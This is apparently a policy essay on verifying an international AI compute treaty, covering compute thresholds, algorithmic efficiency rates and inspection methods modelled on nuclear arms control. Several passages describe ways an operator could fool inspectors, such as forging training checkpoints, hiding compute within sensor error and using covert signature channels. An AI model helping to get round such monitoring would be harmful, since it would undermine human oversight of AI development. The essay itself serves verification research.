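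Attacks on whole networks are also cheap to attempt, though they have so far been less successful. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, a long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the closed models they resembled. GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11 of 32, and the simulation included no defenders.

Other harmful uses need many copies running at once. The table gives a rough number of chips for each, assuming that a server reads 20,000 tokens and writes 5,000 tokens every second and is busy around the clock.

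| Use | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Write one browser exploit in two days | 1 | 8 |
| Talk to 50 million people for ten minutes a day each | 350 | 2,800 |
| Read 10,000 words a day from each of 50 million people | 390 | 3,100 |
| Run a million automated researchers or hackers continuously | 10,000 | 80,000 |

The uses in the middle rows of the table need fewer chips than the usual argument about inference suggests. A government could run propaganda or surveillance on a medium-sized country with about 3,000 chips, which draw around four megawatts, and last year's open-weight model might be good enough for both. Chip accounting would hardly constrain a state that wanted to do this to its own people, because any plausible agreement would leave it at least that many chips.

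A register would help most with the bottom row. A million tireless AI researchers might give a country a decisive lead, which the United States and China fear from each other. Running them would take 80,000 chips, about 0.4% of the world's stock. If that share of registered chips had gone missing, 750 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The checks would reveal a secret workforce, but not one running openly on declared chips, and a large country would have far more than 80,000 of those.

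For the top row, chip control would have to reach individual servers. The world's stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents would fill 2.5 million servers at eight chips each. Even MIRI's draft doesn't go that far, since it would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring. Those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-weight model that someone else has trained.

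## Does a limit on compute keep its meaning?

Most proposals for AI safeguards depend on a compute threshold. The equivalent number in nuclear safeguards has lasted. The IAEA has counted 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity since the 1970s. Critics say that figure was too high from the start, not that it has become outdated.

A chain reaction continues only if enough neutrons hit another nucleus before they escape. The amount of material needed depends on the nucleus, the density of the metal and what surrounds it. Designers can use less plutonium by compressing it harder, but only up to a limit. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

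Enrichment became far more efficient, but inspectors still look for the same 25 kg of uranium-235. A limit on electricity would have become weaker over time, because modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity that diffusion plants did. If negotiators in 1960 had allowed each country enough power to enrich one bomb's worth of uranium a year, a centrifuge plant could later have enriched enough for about fifty bombs within the same limit.

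FLOP are like the electricity in this example. They measure the computation that goes into a model, and developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount.

### The thresholds governments have set

| Rule | Threshold | Status | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Passed in 2024, in force | The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce that risk |
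| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Issued in 2023, revoked in January 2025 | The developer had to report the training run and its safety tests to the government |
| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 FLOP | Passed in 2025 | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents |

These rules use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look. If the limit is wrong, a harmless developer has to do some extra paperwork, or a risky model goes unexamined until someone notices. MIRI's draft agreement uses 10^24 FLOP as the limit for a ban, so an error there matters much more. Baker and colleagues treat choosing the limit as a separate problem from verification. Inspectors could prove that a run stayed under a limit even if nobody knew whether that limit still prevented the harm it was meant to prevent.

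The European threshold is already becoming outdated. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate and would fall above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released 30 months later, took about 3.8 × 10^24 and falls below it. On an index that averages ten common tests, GPT-4 scored 21.5 and the DeepSeek model 65.9. Newer models have an advantage on such an index because their developers train for the kinds of task it contains, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. EU law lets the European Commission change the threshold as algorithms improve and designate individual models below it as posing systemic risk.

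### How fast the number drifts

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If better methods cut the compute needed by the same factor each year, then:

compute needed after t years = 10^26 ÷ (yearly factor)^t

Three published estimates of the yearly factor differ widely. The chip counts below assume that each H100 performs 10^15 FLOP per second, and the costs assume about $31,000 per chip, the price in MIRI's draft.

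| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 13,000 | $400 million |
| Threefold | 4 × 10^24 | 480 | $15 million |
| Sixfold | 5 × 10^23 | 60 | $1.9 million |
| Sixteenfold | 2 × 10^22 | 3 | $100,000 |

A threshold of 10^26 would stop catching this ability almost at once. Regulators who lowered it to 10^25 would gain about two years at the threefold rate, 15 months at the sixfold rate and 10 months at the sixteenfold rate. The estimates differ by a factor of about 150 after three years, so negotiators could not simply look up the right limit.

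### How researchers estimated the rates

The threefold rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with each model's size, training data and skill at predicting the next word in standard collections of text. They fitted an equation in which an older model behaves like a newer one with fewer weights and less data. The compute needed to reach a given skill halved about every eight months, so it fell by a little under threefold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later improvements to the model.

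The figure is more uncertain than people who quote it usually mention. An early version of the paper gave a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The conference version by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a 1.5-fold to 64-fold improvement a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, produced the sixfold rate. They put 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then needed to separate the part of each improvement that came from more compute from the part that came from better methods, and used this equation:

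capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. The paper measures k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and gets an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times as much compute.

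Because k is in an exponent, a small error in it changes the answer a great deal. The estimate uses only three families of four models each. Two of them gave a k of about 0.2 and rates of four- or fivefold a year, but the newest, Llama 3.1, gave a k of 0.12 and a rate of twentyfold. The paper questions the Llama 3.1 figure but finds no strong reason to exclude it, so its range runs from onefold, meaning no progress, to fiftyfold.

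The highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which its author calls a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. For each of several capability levels, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell sixteenfold a year on the median line and about sixtyfold on a weighted average. After considering other evidence, the author's best guess is twentyfold, with an 80% range from twofold to two-hundredfold.

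This method measures how little compute a latecomer needs to match an existing model, which is what a government worried about proliferation wants to know. But it is fragile. The rates for individual levels ran from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and the highest came from models released within seven months of each other. The method also picks out the models with the lowest compute estimates, so an estimate that is too low can set the trend. The author found that a few such errors had pushed the rate in an earlier version above two-hundredfold.

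In the discussion under the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic argued that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable, and suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute were driving the results. When the author removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at sixteenfold. The critic still thought the method overestimated progress, but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. The critic predicted that matching a particular DeepSeek model a year later would take about thirteenfold less compute, and the author predicted twentyfold less.

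Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues left out later stages of training, while the MIRI analysis included them, along with the help a latecomer gets from distilling a stronger model. Under a treaty that banned the largest runs, nobody would build stronger models to distill, so latecomers would probably catch up more slowly than MIRI's figures imply.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to doubt the bottom rows of the table. Earlier work had found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main improvements of that period, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain at that scale. The largest improvement was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language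 models, which needed about 8 times less compute than its predecessor to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

If many savings appear only at large scale, dividing 10^26 by the same factor every year becomes less reliable as the run shrinks. A run on three chips might not benefit from methods that work well on 13,000. However, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way from models with at most about 29 million weights, and they did not study distillation or later training.

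Sixfold is a reasonable middle figure for planning a treaty, as long as negotiators remember that little evidence supports it. Threefold looks too low and sixteenfold too high.

### Models that think for longer

Compute thresholds were based on the assumption that developers would improve models mainly by making pre-training larger. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, a growing share of the improvement has come from a form of reinforcement learning. Developers give a pre-trained model problems with answers that software can check, let it write out long attempts, and adjust its weights to favor the attempts that succeed. The finished model then works through hard questions in many steps before it answers.

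Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since those first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It also concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, where the leading models improve by about 0.55 a year. OpenAI therefore gained roughly a year of progress while probably using less training compute, and a treaty that capped training compute at GPT-4.5's level would probably have allowed GPT-5.

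Epoch expected this to be temporary. Reinforcement learning had given large returns because developers had used so little compute for it, and they would soon scale it up until it needed large runs too. Thresholds that count all training compute, as the EU's does, would then catch such training again. But a developer who starts from a published model can skip most of that compute. Ansari notes that further training of an existing model typically takes less than 1% as much compute as its pre-training. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's trillion-weight model, 1% would be 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which one eight-chip server could do in about 12 weeks at full speed.

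Longer reasoning also improves a model's performance without changing its weights. Users can run Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without it, and the training compute is the same either way. According to a comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the model scored 50 with reasoning and 41 without on the same index where GPT-4 scored 21.5.

A model can become more capable by using more compute when it runs. Uranium has no equivalent, since running a reactor for longer doesn't raise the enrichment of its fuel. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustration in which a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. None of the threshold rules that Ansari reviews covers compute used to run a model in this way.

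A developer that trains a model with less compute needs more compute for each answer to get the same performance. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that halving the training compute requires about twice as much compute per answer. If that held across a factor of 100, which is uncertain, a developer could train with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 by using 100 times more compute for each answer. A trillion-weight model performs about two operations per weight for each token, so a 1,000-token answer would normally take 2 × 10^15 FLOP and would now take 2 × 10^17. The extra computation would equal the reduction in training compute after about 500 million answers.

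A company with millions of customers would reach that number quickly and gain little, while a government that wanted ten thousand excellent answers about weapons design would get them almost free. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year.

In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) worries less about this than about better training methods. If a model needs a great deal of reasoning to become dangerous, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those. This is probably right for a secret workforce of a million automated researchers, but it is less reassuring for harms that need only a few good answers.

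### The reply that leaders gain too

Defenders of thresholds point out that better methods help everyone, including the developers with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects. The access effect is that a given ability gets cheaper, so more people can train a model that has it. The paper cites an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so a developer who spends a hundred times more than others stays ahead of them.

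New dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in models from the largest developers. Governments that watch those developers will learn of a new danger before it spreads and have time to prepare. Leading developers also raise their spending faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this argument, because savings that appear only at large scale help the largest developers.

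Pilz and colleagues claim only that such oversight deals with the most severe risks "at least for a time". The ability still spreads, and they want governments to prepare defenses before it does. They also describe cases in which the leaders' advantage shrinks. If performance on a task has a ceiling, as it does for recognizing handwritten digits, smaller developers eventually do the task as well as the leaders. In fields where attack is much easier than defense, which they fear is true of biotechnology, a better model may not protect against attacks that use a worse one.

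How much the reply helps depends on what a treaty is for. Daley's declaration rule is meant to tell each government what its rival's most advanced project is doing, so it should cover the largest training runs, and its threshold ought to rise as those runs grow. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to estimates in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 that caught only the leaders would have to rise to around 10^28 after three years to keep doing so.

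A ban on creating a particular dangerous ability needs the threshold to fall at the rates in the table. A single threshold can't both enforce that ban and single out frontier models. If a treaty left the threshold at 10^26, after three years it would cover many models that are no longer near the frontier, while someone with a few hundred chips could train the model it was meant to prevent.

A ban on training above a compute cap would also weaken the reply, because the largest developers would lose the lead they get from outspending everyone else. Smaller developers could still catch up with those at the cap as methods improved. The most capable legal models would then come from whoever had the best methods, and inspectors can't find those developers by counting chips.

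### What a falling threshold would cost

To keep blocking the same ability, a treaty organization would have to lower its limit every year and watch smaller runs. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, at the threefold rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Watching smaller runs would add to the inspectors' workload. In Shavit's example of ten million chips, inspecting for runs of 10^25 FLOP with his sampling method took 232 inspectors. Each of those chips performs 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second, three times the H100 figure used above.

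| Limit | Chips in a 30-day run at the limit (3 × 10^15 FLOP per second each) | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,300 | 232 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 130 | about 2,300 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 13 | about 21,000 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1 or 2 | More than 100,000, checking most of the world's chips every month |

At the sixfold rate, a limit that started at 10^25 would have to reach 10^23 in about two and a half years.

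More people would also come under inspection. A limit that affects only runs on 13,000 chips covers a few dozen companies and governments. At 480 chips it also covers universities and medium-sized firms, and at 60 it covers a hospital's research department. Almost none of these organizations would be doing anything dangerous, and many would be handling patient records or trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors might also need to enter military data centers and, if consumer hardware became useful for training, monitor privately owned computers.

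To spare smaller users, Baker and colleagues designed their verification system for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. If the dangerous run takes 13,000 chips today, it would need fewer than 1,000 after about 28 months at the threefold rate, 17 at the sixfold rate and 11 at the sixteenfold rate. Their system might still be under construction by then, since several of its parts do not exist yet.

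Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. If such a card performs 10^14 FLOP per second and runs for a year, reaching that point would take nine years at the threefold rate, six at the sixfold rate and under four at the sixteenfold rate. It could take longer, because a graphics card has too little memory for a very large model and because of the scale effects that Gundlach and colleagues found.

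But a treaty would fail earlier, when the chips it lets people keep without monitoring are enough to train the dangerous model. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which on the same assumptions would become enough after about five, three or two years. The treaty organization could then reduce the allowance to a single server or less, but it would have to search homes and offices for equipment that costs as much as a car. Nuclear inspectors have never had to do anything similar, because separated plutonium has no household use.

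The alternative is to slow the drift by restricting research into better training methods. Barnett expects that any pause longer than a few months would need such restrictions. Inspectors could track the relatively small number of people able to advance the field and interview them regularly about their work. A government could still refuse access to its classified programs, and researchers could move to countries outside the agreement. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, interviewing people would reveal much less.

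Since nobody knows the true rate, governments would also argue about each reduction. Daley expects disputes over when better training methods have made the agreed limit obsolete. A government that wanted a higher limit could cite the threefold estimate, while one that wanted a lower limit could cite the sixteenfold estimate. A treaty could avoid yearly negotiations by setting a schedule in advance, such as a limit that falls sixfold each year unless both sides agree otherwise. If that limit started at 10^25 FLOP, within a year and a half inspectors would be responsible for every cluster of a hundred chips.

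## Can inspectors check a declared data center without learning its secrets?

A compute limit is useful only if inspectors can tell whether a run at a declared data center went over it. In the equivalent check for uranium, an inspector can hold a gamma-ray detector against a container and work out the enrichment within minutes, while learning almost nothing else about the plant.

Permitted and forbidden jobs on AI chips use the same kinds of operations and the same hardware. They differ in their code, their data and the amount of computation, and developers' code and data are among their most closely guarded secrets. Inspectors would need a way to use that information without being able to keep it.

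### When proof of compliance helps an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals continue costly arms races because the inspections needed to verify an agreement could also reveal military secrets. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, explains little, because a government could prove its honesty by allowing inspections.

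They model the bargaining between a state that may arm and a rival that watches it. If the watched state admits no inspectors, and both sides value future benefits about as much as present ones, a deal can hold only when:

[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by keeping the deal. G is how much better off the cheater is with the new weapons than if the rival catches and punishes it, and k is the cost of the attempt. Suppose p is 10%, S is 1, G is 5 and k is 0.05. The right side is then 0.45, so d must be at least 39%. If satellites and spies would catch only 20% of attempts, the deal fails.

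Inspectors would make cheating easier to detect. But what they learn may also weaken the watched state in any later conflict, which gives its rival a reason to break the deal. If the access needed to reassure the rival would weaken the watched state that much, no deal is possible. The problem could be worse for AI. Coe and Vaynman assume that both sides know at once when an attempt to arm has succeeded, but a government could keep a finished AI model secret.

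In their best-known case, Iraq in the 1990s, they argue that Iraq had no weapons to hide but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to limit its arms without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. Daley's feedback loop also applies here, since better analysis software makes the same inspection records more revealing.

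*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies suffer most from this trade-off. It classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. The paper finds that almost none of the technologies with both problems, which include drones and cyber weapons, have come under an arms control agreement.

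They class nuclear technology among those whose peaceful and military uses are hard to tell apart. This is consistent with uranium being easy to measure, because a state can build a weapons programme on plants, staff and materials that all have peaceful purposes. They think states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections anyway because the technology is confined to a few places, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the rest of the country.

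AI chips seem to have both problems. A large cloud data center may hold hospital records, bank software and military work alongside a training run. Negotiators could reduce the exposure by requiring developers to do the largest training runs in buildings used for nothing else, though developers could then no longer move chips between jobs.

### Counting warheads without seeing them

American and Russian inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under New START, the inspectors chose a missile at the base they were visiting, and the host told them how many warheads it carried. The inspectors checked that number by counting the shapes under the soft covers. If the host said a covered object was not a warhead, the inspectors could test it with a neutron detector.

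Inspectors living outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk had to distinguish a permitted missile from a banned one with similar parts, while both were in closed canisters. According to Glaser (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*, they used an industrial X-ray machine to confirm that the plant was producing only the permitted missile, which carried a single warhead. Glaser counts about 850 inspections under the treaty that banned the other missile, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and more than 1,100 under START, the forerunner of New START.

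Designers have also built detectors that hide most of their measurements from inspectors. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment to examine a closed container and show inspectors only whether it held weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass. The governments never put it into use. In March 2023, the UN's disarmament research institute and the Swiss army staged a mock inspection at a former military site in Menzingen to confirm that it held no nuclear weapons. The inspectors measured neutrons and gamma rays but stored no data and recorded no gamma-ray spectra, which can reveal what an object is made of.

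In all of these cases, the two sides agreed on a narrow question that inspectors could answer by measuring a physical property. Parties to an AI treaty could agree on an equally narrow question, such as whether a data center carried out an undeclared run above 10^25 FLOP. But answering it requires analyzing code and data rather than measuring a physical property, so both governments would need to trust the computer that does the analysis.

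### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues designed their RAND scheme around four claims that inspectors need to confirm:

- The declared computation is what the chips really did.
- That computation followed the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
- There are no large undeclared clusters of chips.

A cheater will attack whichever claim inspectors check least well, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. The researchers describe six "layers", each of which could in principle test all four claims by itself.

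| Layer | What inspectors would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Signed records of the code, data and models used | The chip's makers may be helping the cheater |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Nobody has a complete method for working out from them what the chips ran |
| Analog sensors | Readings such as power draw, combined with re-runs of declared jobs | Wide margins of error |
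| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Staff may be loyal, or know too little |
| Interviews | Answers that conflict with the declarations | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepts, informants and hacked files | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The researchers call the layers largely independent. That is more convincing for the human sources than for the instruments, because network taps and analog sensors both depend on a secure computer that can analyze the operator's secrets. A flaw in that computer could defeat both instruments.

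### Records made by the chips

On-chip checking starts with secure boot, which restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could record each job and sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced a given model. The chip would also count its certificates, so that the operator could not delete one undetected.

A related feature called Confidential Computing would let inspectors test a model without seeing it. The operator supplies the encrypted weights, and the inspectors supply their encrypted test. The chip decrypts both only for a program that the two sides have examined beforehand, and that program outputs only the result. If the result is a single pass or fail, inspectors can learn very little about the model.

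Both features have to withstand a government that may control the chip's designer and its factory. Ordinary hardware security has failed against much weaker attackers. In 2020, researchers including a graduate student broke a certified security component made by Intel. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related security technologies. Many hardware flaws can't be fixed after manufacture, so the chips may have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would cost about $600 billion.

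To check that a factory has added nothing to the agreed design, inspectors could take a random sample of chips, strip away each chip's layers one at a time (a modern chip can have about 100) and scan them with an electron microscope. Even with a perfect chip, an operator can hide finished weights inside output that looks harmless. The researchers list detecting such disguises as an open problem.

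### Instruments outside the chips

Equipment attached from outside could work with chips that companies already own, and its designers could put security ahead of speed. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and a secure computer would compare the sample with the declared job.

The most informative place for a tap is between individual chips, but the fastest connections there are proprietary, and manufacturers package a chip's memory together with its processor. Taps between whole servers are more practical but reveal less. Traffic between servers can reach about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so inspectors could keep only a small part of it. The harder problem, which the researchers call unsolved, is to show from that part that the cluster ran only the declared code.

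Analog sensors would measure power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors would use the readings for a kind of material balance, subtracting the hours that the declared jobs should have taken from the hours that chips were active. The time a job should take is hard to estimate because chips rarely run at full speed. Depending on the job and the software, they perform anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of the useful operations they are theoretically capable of.

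For example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours and could perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the operator declares jobs totaling 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40% of the maximum. If inspectors accept 40% as normal, the declared jobs account for all the chip-hours. But if the operator can reach 50%, it can finish those jobs in 24 days and use the other six for 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP of secret work, more than twice the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. If inspectors assume 50% instead, an honest operator that manages only 40% will seem to be hiding 1.44 million chip-hours.

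The uncertainty in this example is 20%, compared with about 1% in the accounts of a plutonium reprocessing plant. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the detailed pattern of power use with what the declared job should produce, and helping honest operators run their chips more efficiently. They acknowledge that sensors suit agreements in which a little hidden computation would do no great harm.

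### Re-running a sample of the work

Sensors can show how much computation the chips did, but not what they computed. To check what they computed, inspectors would repeat part of the computation, as in Shavit's scheme. They would start from a randomly chosen checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, and see whether the declared data and code produce weights close to those in the next checkpoint.

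They would do this on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides guard. Inspectors would supply the machines and make sure that nobody tampers with them. The operator would control the room, watch the inspectors and limit the information that leaves, ideally to just a verdict. This arrangement is the closest AI equivalent to the covers over warheads.

A cheater's best response is to forge the record. It could train a forbidden model, then prepare checkpoints and data that seem to lead to a harmless one. It could also join the records of two different runs. If a record has 1,000 segments and only one of them contains the join, inspectors who re-run 50 at random have a 5% chance of checking that one. So they would also need tests that take little compute and can be run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

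Other defenses make forgery harder. Inspectors could require a random starting point and a random order of training data, so that the operator can't arrange the data to steer the result. They could also check whether each checkpoint has partly memorized the data most recently used to train it, as a real one does. Experiments that Choi and others published in 2023 support these tests, but researchers have tried the tests only on a limited scale, and nobody has proved that they would defeat every forgery.

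Random ordering also doesn't work when the model generates its own training data as it learns, which is how developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. Inspectors would then have to look for manipulation in the generated data.

Exact repetition is also hard, because large calculations can give slightly different results each time they run. Engineers can remove this randomness with fairly little overhead when a model is answering questions. For training, inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept, and a cheater could try to stay within that limit.

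### The people at the site

Inspectors could check a company's declaration by interviewing its employees, and large projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Under the RAND scheme, employees would regularly visit an office that inspectors had secured. If everyone goes and each visit lasts equally long, the employer can't tell who reported something. Inspectors could show an employee the relevant part of the declaration and ask whether it matches what the employee knows. The two sides would agree on the permitted questions beforehand, to keep inspectors from asking about trade secrets.

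Interviews would use the same arrangement to catch people who did not intend to reveal anything. Intelligence agencies need no arrangement, so their work is the only one of the six layers that could succeed without the suspected government's cooperation.

These methods could start soon and would reveal little about a developer's technology. They would also protect the instruments, because tampering with a chip design or a sensor usually takes several people. But they will weaken if AI systems take over more of the engineering and fewer people know what a data center is doing.

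### What researchers have tried

Most of the tests so far have involved operators who wanted them to succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing to run safety tests confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot showed that the procedure can work between friendly organizations, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could break the versions of Confidential Computing available in 2025. Programmers have published a limited version of the signed certificates.

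Software can recognize training from the outside under good conditions. Ansari reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody had systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. Even without disguise, most flagged jobs could be false alarms if training is rare. If 100 of a site's 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software misclassified 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs.

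Counters built into chips were less advanced in April 2026, when Ansari listed them among ideas that lacked a working prototype. The added chip area is not the obstacle. One design would add 10,000 small security blocks to a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters were designed for finding faults, and an operator could probably falsify them.

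A draft scheme by Naci Cankaya, who works on verifying AI agreements, is designed to work without a chip that both sides trust. Every answer that leaves the data center passes through an optical splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics that sends a copy of the signal to the inspectors' computer. That computer calculates a hash of each answer and sends out only the hash, a serial number and a digital signature. The operator calculates the same hash independently to check that the inspectors have not hidden anything in it.

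The inspectors later choose some answers at random. The operator brings the original question and the model's weights to a sealed room in the data center, where computers belonging to each side repeat the calculation and compare the hashes. The inspectors' computer may examine everything in the room but send out only a signed verdict. If 10,000 random checks all succeed, the inspectors can be 95% sure that no more than about 0.03% of the answers broke the rules. At a site that gives 100 million answers a day, that could still be about 30,000 forbidden answers a day.

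The signatures could also leak secrets. In 1978, the United States considered a way to let the Soviet Union count the missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, found that the signatures on the system's messages could secretly carry enough information to reveal the locations. An inspectors' computer that signs millions of hashes a day would give them a much larger hidden channel, unless its designers chose a signature method that can't carry hidden information.

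Cankaya's scheme is a proposal, and much of it still needs engineering work. He designed it for models that answer questions. Checking a training run this way would be harder, because the chips constantly exchange results and an auditor might have to use much of the data center to repeat one stretch of training.

Funding for this research has been modest. According to Baker and colleagues, grants for one leading family of devices that guard chips from outside totaled $4.1 million in 2024, and funders announced a further $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. The 2024 grants would have bought about 130 H100 chips.

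### Auditors instead of instruments

Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments don't need to wait for any of this. They propose that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Their article came out a week after more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development.

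Human auditors can investigate in ways that no available instrument can. After reading a company's training logs, an auditor can ask why a cluster was busy for three weeks in March and then ask to see the results. A company would also find it much harder to forge all its emails, budgets and code history than to forge one training record. Auditors could start within months, whereas the technical layers still need years of development.

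Coe and Vaynman expect governments to refuse access this comprehensive. Baker and colleagues also consider human auditors, but want to limit how much information they can take out, perhaps by physically isolating volunteers. Limits on outgoing data would not stop an auditor from remembering a better training method. The leading country would lose more this way, so American companies would probably object first. If each country used only its own citizens as auditors, the secrets would be safer, but the other country would have little reason to believe the findings.

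How much a leak would matter depends on how long the secrets stay valuable. A warhead design remains sensitive for decades, but open-weight models trail the leading models by about half a year, which suggests that many of a leading developer's methods do not stay exclusive for long. A government that wanted an agreement badly enough might accept losing a few months of its lead. It would be much less likely to admit the same auditors to a military data center, and their access to companies would not extend to one.

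Recruiting auditors would also be difficult, because leading AI companies would want to hire anyone able to audit them. According to Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at those companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### How much access states have allowed

Past treaties offer some evidence of which of these arrangements governments would accept. *Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, uses Uppsala University's database to score 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. The score combines six features, including the number of checking methods, how deep inspectors can go, and whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them.

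| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1987) | 53.7 |
| Nuclear deal with Iran (2015) | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but there are large exceptions. The ban on biological weapons has almost no verification because its members never agreed on a verification protocol. Miars and colleagues conclude that strong checks depend more on political symmetry than on how dangerous the weapon is, as when Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand checks of each other.

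The scores come from a two-day workshop in April 2026 and depend on weights the researchers chose. The Antarctic Treaty ranks near the bottom even though it lets its members' observers enter any station at any time. The Iran deal also fits the theory of symmetry poorly, since Iran accepted intensive inspection without gaining any right to inspect the countries it negotiated with. Iran did so in return for sanctions relief, and nobody could put comparable pressure on the United States or China.

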